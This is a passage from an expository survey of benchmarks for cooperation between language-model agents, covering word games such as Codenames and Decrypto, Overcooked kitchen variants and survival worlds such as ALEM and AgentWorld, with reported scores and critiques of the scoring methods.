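Suppose the coins are +1, −1 and +1. The formula gives 0.45, so action 0 is slightly better. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out and she starts at 0.70 and favours action 1. Bob infers from her choice that b₁ is +1. He adds his own coin, gets 0.55, and also favours action 1.

If Bob sends only his preferred action, Alice learns nothing, because he would have chosen action 1 with either coin, and they settle on the worse action. If he sends the number 0.55, she can infer that his coin is −1, since the other result would have given 0.85. She then calculates 0.45 and switches to action 0. When the players exchange only actions, they choose the less likely one in a quarter of cases.

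This works only if the players' probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, moves a player rates at 70% turn out to be correct about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues tried the idea with language models in the maze task, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than the name of a move. Adjusting the probabilities to match how often the rated moves had proved correct improved the decisions of every model tested. Language models can evidently use a partner's uncertainty, but they don't report their own reliably enough without such adjustment.

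### Clues that suit the listener

In word games, both players may know all the words and still fail because they associate the words differently. The board game *Codenames* puts 25 words on the table. The clue-giver knows which ones belong to the team and gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "metal, 3". The guesser tries to pick the matching words while avoiding the one "assassin" word, which loses the game if picked.

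Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B with copies of themselves and with each other. They also tested GloVe and Word2Vec, older programs that judge how closely words are related from the words that appear near them in large collections of text. Each pairing played 100 games. The score is the number of turns needed to find all nine of the team's words, so lower is better, and a loss counts as 25. The averages below combine the results by type of pairing.

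| Clue-giver and guesser | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe with itself | 5.2 | 0% |
| Word2Vec with itself | 6.8 | 0% |
| GloVe with Word2Vec | 12.3 | 23% |
| Language models with copies | 10.5 | 15% |
| Language models with each other | 10.9 | 17% |

The older programs play very well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, as self-play agents do in Hanabi. The language models do almost as well when they change partners, but their scores are much worse to begin with. o1-preview did better than these four models, with 8.4 turns, though it played only with a copy of itself.

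Some pairs of language models still worked better together than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambitious clues that covered about two words each. It lost 30% of its games with GPT-4o as its guesser, but only 18% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stopped guessing early on 18% of turns. Ambitious clues are safer when the guesser stops in time. The scoring exaggerates this effect because one loss counts as much as several slow wins. When Sonnet and GPT-4o did win, they needed an average of only 6.9 turns, fewer than any other pairing of the four models.

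How the test harness handles invalid answers also affects these scores. Stephenson and colleagues let a model retry up to ten times after an invalid answer. In a sample game from *MINDGAMES* (2026), a guesser found two words for the clue "metal, 3" and then lost the rest of the turn because its next guess was invalid.

Newer models do well in a game modelled on *Wavelength*, where a clue has to point to a position between two opposites, such as 70 on a scale from cold to hot. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), six models averaged between 14.8 and 17.9 points out of 20. GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5, but the order of the leading models is uncertain because each played only about 35 games.

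*Decrypto* makes clues harder to choose because an opponent also hears them. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one hint for each digit, perhaps *bass*, *Zeus* and *takeoff*. Bob tries to work out the code, and so does Eve, who can't see the keywords and relies on the hints and the history of earlier rounds. Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if they last eight rounds.

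Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found no drop in performance when different language models played together instead of copies of the same model. The models had more trouble understanding people's hints. To test this, the researchers recorded ten games between human partners, then replayed Alice's hints with a model in Bob's place. The human Bobs had won 40% of the games, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17%, DeepSeek R1 won 7% and GPT-4o won 3%. Claude made only slightly more decoding errors than the human Bobs, about 13 over the ten games compared with 11. A replay puts the model at a disadvantage because Alice chose her later hints after seeing how a human Bob had understood the earlier ones, and she couldn't adjust to the model's mistakes.

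Lupu and colleagues also asked models playing Alice to predict what Eve would guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, although she did so only about half the time. They even predicted this for the first turn, when Eve has no history and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. The models failed to take Eve's point of view, and they also failed to act on their own prediction, because an Alice who expected Eve to succeed should have chosen other hints.

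In *Concept*, the clue-giver combines symbols from a fixed set of 118 instead of using their own words. For example, the symbols for metal, building and a blue, white and red flag might stand for the Eiffel Tower. For *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) collected about 1,000 rounds in each of four languages from an online games site and had seven models guess from the human clues, presented as text. In English, people found the answer in 92% of rounds. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found it in 35%, or 39% excluding rounds with incomplete clues. On complete rounds in the other languages, the best scores were 34% in Spanish, 25% in French and 24% in Dutch.

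The gap is smaller than these figures suggest. The models had ten guesses per round, while people could keep guessing and solved only 63% of rounds within their first ten. Most of the models also had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-120B could reason but sometimes used up its allowance before answering.

Those scores come from a version in which the model sees the final set of clues. In another version, it receives the clues step by step, along with people's wrong guesses, and every model did worse. DeepSeek V3 did best, solving 31% of all rounds. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that models struggle to see why the clue-giver changed the clues, and observed models repeating wrong answers listed in the prompt. But the step-by-step version also allows only as many guesses as the people made, often fewer than ten. The clue-giver was also correcting a person's misunderstanding, which the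 model may not have shared.

Models also give different clues from people. In *Dixit*, a player gives a clue that should let some of the other players, but not all of them, identify a picture. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares 4,200 clues from models with 350 from people for the same sets of pictures. People tended to use cultural references, while models described the picture. A plain description reliably helps a stranger find the right card, but the clue-giver scores nothing if everyone finds it.

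## Cooking games: dividing work with partners of different habits

In *Overcooked*, two cooks act at the same time in one small kitchen, unlike players in a word game, who take turns. The cooks have to divide both the work and the floor space. The research version is a grid with onion and dish dispensers, pots, counters and a serving point. On each step, a cook can move, wait or use whatever is on the tile in front of them. A cook can carry only one item at a time, so the cooks fetch the three onions for each soup one by one. Under *CollabBench*'s rules, a full pot takes 20 steps to cook. Xu and colleagues shortened the cooking to five steps and the whole game to 50, so soup counts from different versions aren't comparable.

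Two cooks cannot stand on the same tile, so if they meet in a narrow passage, neither gets through until one backs away. They can also waste effort by duplicating work. If both fetch a dish for the same soup, one has to put the dish down before doing anything else.

The five standard kitchens make different parts of coordination difficult. In Cramped Room, either cook can do every job, and the main problem is staying out of each other's way. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area with everything needed, but at different distances, so the pair works faster if each cook does the jobs closest to them. Coordination Ring and the larger Counter Circuit are loops around a central counter, where the cooks block each other least if both go the same way round. Forced Coordination puts a counter between the cooks, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving point on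 the other, so neither can make a soup alone.

### Recipes that need both cooks

In most of these kitchens, one cook may earn a good score by doing most of the work. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that possibility by extending the Forced Coordination design to 30 longer recipes. One agent, Alice, has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender. The other, Bob, has the pot, oven and serving point. They share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe, so they have to exchange messages as well as food. For a tomato soup, Alice might chop a tomato, put it on the counter for Bob to cook, and then pass him a dish.

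The recipes have six difficulty levels, with five recipes at each. Sun and colleagues tested 13 models. They paired each model with a copy of itself and allowed one and a half times the shortest possible completion time. The table gives the share of 50 attempts that succeeded at each level for five of the models, all from early 2025 or before.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
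| Fewest actions needed | 7 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 27 | 34 |
| Fewest collaborative actions | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 64% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 70% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger models did better on short recipes, but even the good ones did much worse from level 4 onwards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the best results overall, but it used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and still declined sharply on the longer recipes. Reasoning training is evidently not enough by itself, because o1-mini, another reasoning model, failed almost every level 2 recipe. Ten people who did the same tasks, with ten seconds per step to think and communicate, scored well at every level, so the time limit is not unreasonable.

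A longer recipe gives more chances for mistakes, but that explains only part of the drop. GPT-4o completed 94% of level 1 recipes, which need two collaborative actions, and that would correspond to about 97% success per action. If that rate held and the actions were independent, the model would complete about 76% of level 4 recipes and 56% of level 6 recipes. It actually completed 34% and 4%, so individual steps must also go wrong more often in long recipes. Sun and colleagues found this directly when they compared identical collaborative steps at different points in a recipe and saw that models did worse on the later ones.

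### Measuring the work as well as the dish

A success rate treats a team that burns out on the first step like one that runs out of time with the dish on the counter. Sun and colleagues therefore compare each cook's actions with the correct sequences for the recipe, which they wrote out by hand. If the correct sequence has *m* actions, and the cook takes *n* actions of which *d* match it in the right order, the score is

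1.9025*d* / (*m* + 0.9025*n*)

The best match counts if there are several correct sequences, and the team's progress score is the average for the two cooks.

Suppose the correct sequence has ten actions. A cook who completes all ten but adds four useless ones scores 0.84. One who does the first six perfectly and then stops scores 0.74, although the team never serves anything. Progress scores therefore fall less abruptly than success rates. At level 5, GPT-4o succeeded in 2% of attempts but had a progress score of 29 out of 100. The measure is practical here because the recipes are rigid enough for a person to list every good sequence. In a more open game, it would score a sensible but unlisted plan as a mistake.

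### Asking for help and giving it

Sun and colleagues use the same comparison to measure requesting and responding separately. A request counts as correct if the requested action would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as correct if the action the partner takes raises it. Asking for a dish too early, or when it is already on the counter, earns no credit.

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at asking. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' training in following instructions, and they regard asking as the main bottleneck. Asking is also harder than responding. To ask well, an agent has to know where the team is in the recipe, notice that it cannot do the next step itself, and choose the right moment. An agent that receives a clear request can skip most of this work. Much of the work is planning, which would be difficult even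 if the agent understood its partner perfectly.

To find causes, the researchers measured which parts of the prompt the models gave most weight to when writing a reply. Models gave more weight to the recipe when their requests failed, and more to the rules for collaborating when their requests were correct. Agents that failed when responding had relied too much on the partner's instructions and too little on the state of the kitchen. The researchers then forced the attention of two Qwen2.5 models towards the successful pattern and generated the replies again. Performance on the previously wrong replies improved by 35% to 64%, and the correct ones mostly stayed correct. This is fairly good evidence that misplaced attention causes some of the failures, at least in these two models. A random disturbance might also have improved some wrong replies, but it should have spoiled many of the correct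 ones too.

Later work suggests that finishing the dish has become a less useful test of teamwork. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 follow-up, paired agents from three model families in the same benchmark. Agents often achieved high success rates while taking redundant actions, answering their partner's requests late or never, and needing frequent corrections from the software that checks each move. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role. Prompting the agents to reason about their partner's mind improved some of these measures but did not reliably remove the problems.

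The follow-up also adds kitchens where either agent could finish alone, so cooperation is useful only if it saves effort. *Theory of Scene* (2026) makes a similar change and also stops the agents from sending requests. Both agents know the recipe and can reach every station, though only one can use a station at a time. Nearly every attempt produced a dish, whichever method controlled the agents, so the experiment measures how many dishes a team delivers in 50 steps. These results are consistent with the earlier collapse, because an open kitchen requires neither handovers nor explaining the recipe.

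### Guessing what a silent partner will do

In the original game, the cooks usually cannot talk, so an agent has to work out from its partner's movements which jobs to leave to it. An unfamiliar partner may be unable to do a job or may be in the habit of leaving it to others. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests the first possibility with cooks that lack particular abilities, such as handling vegetables, cutting or delivering. Knowing what the partner can do rules out some divisions of labour, but in *Overcooked* many different ones score about equally well, so the agent still has to find out which one its partner is following.

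*ProAgent* (2023) introduced an early LLM agent for this problem, which predicts what its partner intends to do before choosing its own next job. If the partner is carrying an onion towards a pot that already holds two onions, the agent should predict that the pot will soon be full and fetch a dish.

The harness then compares the prediction with what the partner does. If the partner puts the onion on a counter instead, the harness corrects the prediction in the agent's memory, and the model reads the corrected record before its next decision. The agent revises its belief only through the text it receives, so it can adjust to a new partner within a game if the model draws the right conclusion from the correction.

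The original experiments tested ProAgent and five kinds of trained agent in 36 ordered pairs, covering both seats in all five kitchens. Researchers still use ProAgent's design for comparison. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) includes a version for a burrito kitchen that prompts the model to infer its silent teammate's intention from the teammate's position, held object and nearby stations.

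### Simulating the partner before each move

An agent may correctly guess its partner's next job and still make a poor decision if that decision causes a traffic jam ten steps later. *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DTPAgent, which tries to look further ahead by using one language model to predict the partner's actions and another to predict how the kitchen will change and whether the team will score. Both models receive examples of what has happened so far, a collection that grows with every step, and neither is trained on the game.

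Before each move, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It takes one of its possible actions and asks the first model what the partner would do at the same time.
2. It asks the second model for the resulting state and reward.
3. It picks its own next action at random and repeats the predictions until the simulated game ends.
4. It runs ten such simulations for each possible first action and records the highest total reward among the ten.
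5. It plays the action with the best record.

Later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Taking the highest total instead of the average makes sense because the agent's simulated later moves are random and mostly bad, but it also makes the agent optimistic. Suppose three simulations of one action give 20 points each, while three of another give 0, 0 and 40. The agent chooses the second action, even if the 40 depended on the partner doing something unlikely or on a mistaken prediction.

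Jing and colleagues built the agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and paired it with human proxies for 50 games in each player position in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Points in first seat | Points in second seat | Partner actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 168.8 | 172.0 | 53.1% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 219.2 | 206.0 | 62.4% |
| Coordination Ring | 98.0 | 132.0 | 49.8% |
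| Forced Coordination | 108.0 | 54.0 | 51.5% |
| Counter Circuit | 116.8 | 120.0 | 59.3% |

DTPAgent generally scored higher than five kinds of trained agent and three LLM agents, including ProAgent. It also generally did best when the other agents took turns as its partner. Its lead was especially large in the first seat of Forced Coordination, though it earned only half as many points in the second seat. All the LLM agents ran on the same small model, which makes the comparison fair but gives little indication of how ProAgent would do with a stronger one. DTPAgent's scores were broadly similar with four other models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

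The language model's predictions of its partner's actions were right just over half the time, compared with about 17% for random guesses. Copying the partner's action from the most similar earlier situation was hardly better than guessing, at 14% to 24%. Replacing the model's predictions with either method also lowered the team's score, so the predictions do contribute to the result. Because the scores are averages over whole games, they don't show how much the agent learned about a particular partner during play.

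Scores generally rose, though not in every case, when Jing and colleagues increased the number of simulations per action from 1 to 20. The number of model calls rises in proportion. With six possible actions, ten simulations of each and two model calls per simulated step, looking 20 steps ahead takes 2,400 calls for a single move. Jing and colleagues suggest reducing this by reusing earlier predictions and abandoning unpromising simulations. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model instead writes one decision tree that predicts the partner's behaviour and another that chooses the agent's action. The paper compares this method with ProAgent on score, number of model calls and time per decision.

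### Strange situations or clashing habits

*OvercookedV2* traced many of the failures between trained agents to narrow training, and illustrates the problem with a modified version of the game Cat and Dog. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which lights up. Bob can therefore always identify the animal by checking whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners because they had learned only about the bulbs their own partner used. An agent that practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

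The researchers tested how much of the trouble in the kitchens has this cause by training ten agents separately in self-play, then training another ten the same way but from more varied starting positions. They took these positions from games between different agents, saving every tenth moment. An agent might start with its partner in an odd corner or with onions on an unusual counter, but it still practised only with itself.

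| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, varied starts nearly eliminated the gap. In the two loop-shaped kitchens, they roughly doubled the cross-play scores, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained, so clashing habits may still matter there. Self-play scores rose too, so part of the improvement came from better cooking in general. The test also favoured the agents somewhat, because they had practised in situations taken from games among the same group.

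The Cramped Room layout shows a limit of testing trained agents only with each other. Ordinary self-play agents had no trouble with one another there, but the researchers found that when a person left plates on several counters, some of the agents from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. These agents could have made more soup without agreeing on anything new with their partner, but they had no useful response to the plates on the counters.

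In principle, two cooks who can see everything need few conventions. Each can work out a good joint plan from the current state and start on their own part. They fail only if their plans conflict immediately, such as when both step into the same passage.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

The redesigned game makes players depend on each other's information. Cooks can see only a short distance, their starting positions can vary, and the required recipe changes at random. A display shows the recipe, but in the new kitchens only one cook can see it. The kitchens offer different ways to pass the information on:

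- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe to both. Placing an ingredient on a counter as a signal costs nothing but requires a shared code.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can try a signal, see the result and build a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, the players get neither the button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the right ingredient in the pot and rely on the partner to understand and continue.

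Each kitchen has a simple and a harder layout. The table lists cross-play scores for the simple layouts, where wrong deliveries can push the total below zero.

| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-play | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Practice with many earlier agents | 46 | 6 | 1 |

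The self-play agents scored between 145 and 172 with their own training partners. With other partners, they sometimes stopped altogether or kept delivering the wrong dish, because agents interpreted an ingredient on the middle counter differently. Varied starts helped much less than in the original game, except in Demo Cook, where adding the right ingredient is a signal with an obvious meaning. The agents that practised with many others avoided negative average scores but cooked poorly even in self-play, perhaps because the group of practice partners was small. Scores also varied widely between pairings.

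A method that improves trained agents' scores in the original kitchens may therefore only be making them less fragile. The earlier results still matter, since a useful teammate has to cope with odd situations, but they are weak evidence that an agent can settle on a convention with a stranger. Good scores from LLM agents such as ProAgent and DTPAgent are weak evidence too, because these agents can do well there by finding a useful task and staying out of their partner's way.

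The *OvercookedV2* experiments did not include LLM agents. Grounded Coordination poses much the same choice as Cat and Dog, where several language models wrongly preferred the free signal. They may do better in the kitchens with delivery feedback, as they did in the ten-round version of Cat and Dog.

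## Survival and crafting worlds played by teams of agents

In a survival world, players roam a large map, gather wood and stone, make better tools and try to stay alive, often for hundreds of moves. They also have to decide what is worth doing, whereas players in *Overcooked* know from the start what the team has to make. Teammates may be out of sight for much of the game, so a team can miss a valuable task because nobody suggested meeting to do it.

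*Minecraft* is the best-known game of this kind, and researchers have built several team benchmarks on it. MineLand puts up to 64 agents with physical needs and limited senses into one world. TeamCraft gives its agents images as well as text, MineCollab gives them cooking, crafting and building tasks, and PillagerBench has teams compete against each other. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that *Minecraft* makes agents spend much of their effort on navigating in three dimensions and placing blocks, which hides differences in teamwork. The newer benchmarks below mostly use two-dimensional worlds with simpler controls.

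### Joint tasks in a survival world

ALEM, the game in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026), extends Craftax-Coop, a survival game with roles and trading that *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) introduced for agents trained by trial and error. Three players (a forager, a miner and a warrior) start on the surface and can descend through nine levels. A game lasts up to 10,000 steps and ends early if all three die. On each step, a language model receives a description of what is nearby and how its teammates are doing, along with its own last eight observations and actions. It then chooses one action and can also message the team and write private notes for later.

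The tasks differ in how closely players have to time their actions. In the loosest tasks, one player gathers wood for a pickaxe, and much later another uses the pickaxe to mine stone. In a handover, one player starts a job, such as digging out a block, and a second has to finish it within a few steps. The strictest tasks require two or three players to stand on different sides of the same tree, face it and act on the same turn.

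Some simultaneous tasks give nothing to a player who acts alone. Others give a small reward for a solo attempt and a bonus for a joint one, so a player has to judge whether waiting for teammates is worthwhile. In every new game, the software randomly selects which trees, ores, creatures and building sites are joint tasks and how many players each one needs, so a team cannot succeed by memorising a routine. The description lists these requirements for every target in view, so the agents don't have to discover them.

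### How the difficulty setting and the scores work

The parameter α sets the difficulty and is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. As α rises, the map and the number of joint tasks stay the same, but the tasks allow less room for error and more of them need all three players.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |
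| Longest time allowed for a handover | 17 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps |
| Chance that a solo attempt fails where solo attempts are possible | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The team earns points the first time any of its players reaches a goal on a fixed list. Ordinary goals, such as making a stone pickaxe, are worth 217 points altogether, and joint goals are worth 159. The researchers report each kind as a percentage of its own maximum. If B is the ordinary score and C the joint score, the total is

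(217B + 159C) / 376

On Hard, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on ordinary goals and 17.5% on joint ones, for a total of 15.4%. Low totals are expected because the list includes goals many levels down.

### What the teams scored

Thirteen language models played with copies of themselves, the Gemini and GPT models in 10 games at each difficulty and the open models in 20. Their average total was about 6% on every setting. These are the results on Hard:

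| Team | Ordinary goals | Joint goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Hand-written program that sees everything | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
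| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary goals but did worse on joint goals than Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. It did help its teammates and traded more than any other model (48.9 trades, against 29.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But trading is easy to coordinate, because a request stays open for ten turns and a player can answer it from any distance. Reviving a fallen teammate requires going to them, and Gemini did this about twice as often as GPT-5.4.

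The language models' average score hardly changes with difficulty, whereas the total for the agents trained for a billion steps drops from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. According to the researchers, most of the language models complete so few joint tasks that stricter conditions make little difference. Gemini did best on simultaneous tasks that give nothing to a solo player, but earned only 18% of the points, and the next best models earned 9%.

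On building sites, Gemini earned 7% of the available points, the other language models earned 2% at most, and the agents trained for a billion steps earned none. Building a shelter requires ten wood and five stone, then a joint action at the right place. A player that learns only by trial and error rarely finds that sequence, but a language model can read it in the rules.

Gemini's joint score is about equal to that of agents trained for a billion steps in the same setting. Part of its advantage may be that it can explain a plan in sentences, while the trained agents can send only a few fixed signals. The trained agents were still improving when the researchers stopped training them, and the best reached a total of 18% on Hard after three billion steps.

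The human result comes from three of the game's designers, who shared a keyboard and talked freely. They stopped after 455 steps with everyone alive, so they would probably have scored more by continuing. Their lead over Gemini came almost entirely from ordinary goals. They were only 1.4 points ahead on joint goals, though Gemini's games could run much longer. A single session by people who know the game so well is weak evidence of what other human teams would score. The designers reached 26.6% in their only session on Easy, and all three died after 478 steps.

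The test covered models from April 2026 or earlier and included no Claude models. The project keeps an online leaderboard for later results.

### Ordinary work and joint work compete for time

ALEM also examines how much of the difficulty comes from having teammates. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the ordinary points when it played the same world alone, 11.4% with two copies, 10.1% once the players had specialised roles, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. ALEM presents this decline as evidence that coordination adds a difficulty of its own.

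A second experiment suggests that some of the decline comes from how players choose to spend their time. With a full guide to the ordinary game but no instructions about joint tasks, Gemma scored 10.1% on ordinary goals and 0.7% on joint ones. With the instructions and the reminders about nearby joint targets, it scored 7.3% and 8.8%, and its total rose from 6.1% to 8.0%. Players who walk to a meeting point and wait there are not mining or crafting, so a lower ordinary score does not necessarily mean they played worse.

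This experiment also makes it unlikely that the joint scores come from memory. Gemma may well have read about Craftax in training, but knowing the older game barely helped it with the new joint tasks until somebody explained them.

### Messages, notes and reasoning

The researchers then removed parts of the harness one at a time, again on Hard.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro: joint | Gemini 3.1 Pro: ordinary | Gemma 4 31B: joint | Gemma 4 31B: ordinary |
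|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Without messages, Gemini lost more than two-thirds of its joint score but little of its ordinary score. Players can still see where their teammates are, but they cannot agree on the turn when everyone should act. The size of the drop therefore depends on task design as well as the models' skill at talking.

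In one early message, a Gemini player identified a tree that needed three players, assigned each a side to stand on and proposed that they act once everyone was ready. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained questions. The agents mostly announced their plans and told others what to do, and they seldom checked whether a teammate had understood or agreed.

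The two models also used their notes differently, which may be why only Gemini's joint score fell clearly without them. One of Gemini's notes contained a plan to finish a handover on step 9, move west on step 10, and give wood to a teammate on step 11, assuming the teammate would have asked for it by then. Ordered plans appeared in 69% of Gemini's notes and 33% of Gemma's. A typical Gemma note is a single line of positions and health, much of which the next observation would repeat.

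Cutting Gemini's reasoning also shortened its notes from 207 characters to 69 on average and almost eliminated step-by-step plans from them. Some of the damage may therefore have come from poorer notes. The percentages for timing and plans come from another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which classified about 7,200 pieces of text without being shown which model wrote them. It was fairly consistent when it classified some of them twice, but the researchers did not measure its agreement with human readers.

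### Teams made up of different models

The researchers formed six mixed teams on Hard and compared each team's results with the average its three members had achieved when teamed with copies of themselves. All six teams did worse on joint goals, by an average of 3.3 points. Five did better on ordinary goals, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. Two of the teams had the same three models with their roles swapped.

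Mismatched habits are the obvious explanation, and the ALEM paper suggests that the models may differ in how they communicate, how far ahead they plan or how they time their actions. But the game's scoring could produce the same pattern without any mismatch. Suppose three models independently do their part of a task with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. If the task needs all three players, a mixed team succeeds with probability *abc*, while the three uniform teams average (*a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³)/3, which is never smaller. If one successful player is enough, as with ordinary goals, the mixed team does at least as well as the uniform average.

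| Invented example with *a* = 0.9, *b* = *c* = 0.5 | Average of the uniform teams | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Task that needs all three players | 33% | 23% |
| Task that any one player can complete | 92% | 98% |

In a mixed team, a strong player completes ordinary goals for everyone, but joint tasks fail because of the weaker player. Comparing a mixed team's score with the average for teams of equally skilled players is therefore misleading, even if all the players understand each other perfectly.

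In the simple model, a mixed team never scores below its weakest member's uniform team, but one trio did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Gemma models in the table of results scored 5.0% on joint goals with Gemini as the warrior, while the weakest of the three had scored 8.8% with its own copies. Mixed teams in Hanabi, by contrast, scored between their members' self-play results. When the roles were rotated so that Gemini was the miner, the trio reached 8.6%. Each arrangement played only ten games, so the large effect of changing roles needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

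### Specialists in an online role-playing world

In ALEM, any player can attempt any job, though with a lower chance of success at some of them. AgentWorld, which appeared in September 2026, makes its agents much more dependent on each other. Its 100 hand-written tasks place 3 to 20 agents in a large online role-playing world with different skills, equipment and starting places. Each task allows 25 to 55 rounds, and in each round every agent makes one move in turn. A single command covers a whole activity, such as walking to a tree and cutting it, so the results don't depend on how well an agent can steer its character. An agent sees only its own surroundings and learns about everything else through chat.

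In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to produce a magic staff, which takes five sticks and a bead. One log makes four sticks, so the lumberjack has to deliver at least two logs. Someone who can make a staff then needs both the sticks and the bead, which the wizard is carrying. A short program checks at the end whether anyone on the team is holding a staff.

Shu and colleagues tested four models, mainly the smaller and cheaper versions that companies offer, each in teams of copies:

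| | Tasks completed | Contributing actions, all tasks | Contributing actions, successful tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 32.0% | 60.9% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 20.6% | 57.1% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 12.5% | about 62.5% | 7.5 |

Twenty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any model. Models did worst on tasks that the designers classed as coordination (12% on average across the models) and construction (20%), which need several agents to be ready at the same time. A large team can still do well. For example, 20 copies of Gemini 3 Flash finished a trading task in six rounds.

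### Which actions helped

The two middle columns of the table use a measure that Shu and colleagues call causal collaboration effectiveness. It is meant to separate a team that worked together from one in which a single agent did everything while the others wandered about. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff.
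2. It moves back one round and decides, for each action in that round, whether it helped to make any action already on the list possible. If so, it adds the action to the list.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the first round.
4. The score is the number of actions on the list divided by the number of actions that all the agents took.

In one successful attempt at the staff task, the three agents took 27 actions, 12 of which contributed to making the staff, so the score is 12/27, or 44%. The lumberjack passed logs to the woodworker in round 2 and to the wizard in round 4, and both transfers counted because later crafting depended on them.

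GPT-4.1's individual judgements seem reasonable. A person who independently labelled 84 actions agreed with it on 69, and replacing GPT-4.1 with either of two other judges did not change the ranking of the four models.

The average share of actions that contribute mostly reflects the success rate, because a failed task counts as zero however much useful work the agents did. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contribute even for the best model, and that DeepSeek wastes nearly 88% of its actions, but DeepSeek failed 80% of its tasks. In successful games, between 57% and 65% of actions contributed, and DeepSeek was in the middle of that range. The average also leaves out useful work by teams that failed. Gemini's unsuccessful teams still reached about 41% of their checkpoints on average.

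A perfect score isn't always possible, because it requires every agent to act in every round. A wizard who sensibly waits for sticks therefore lowers the team's score. Shu and colleagues also define the measure for each agent separately, which is a better way to find a player who contributed nothing.

### Talking more, and talking too late

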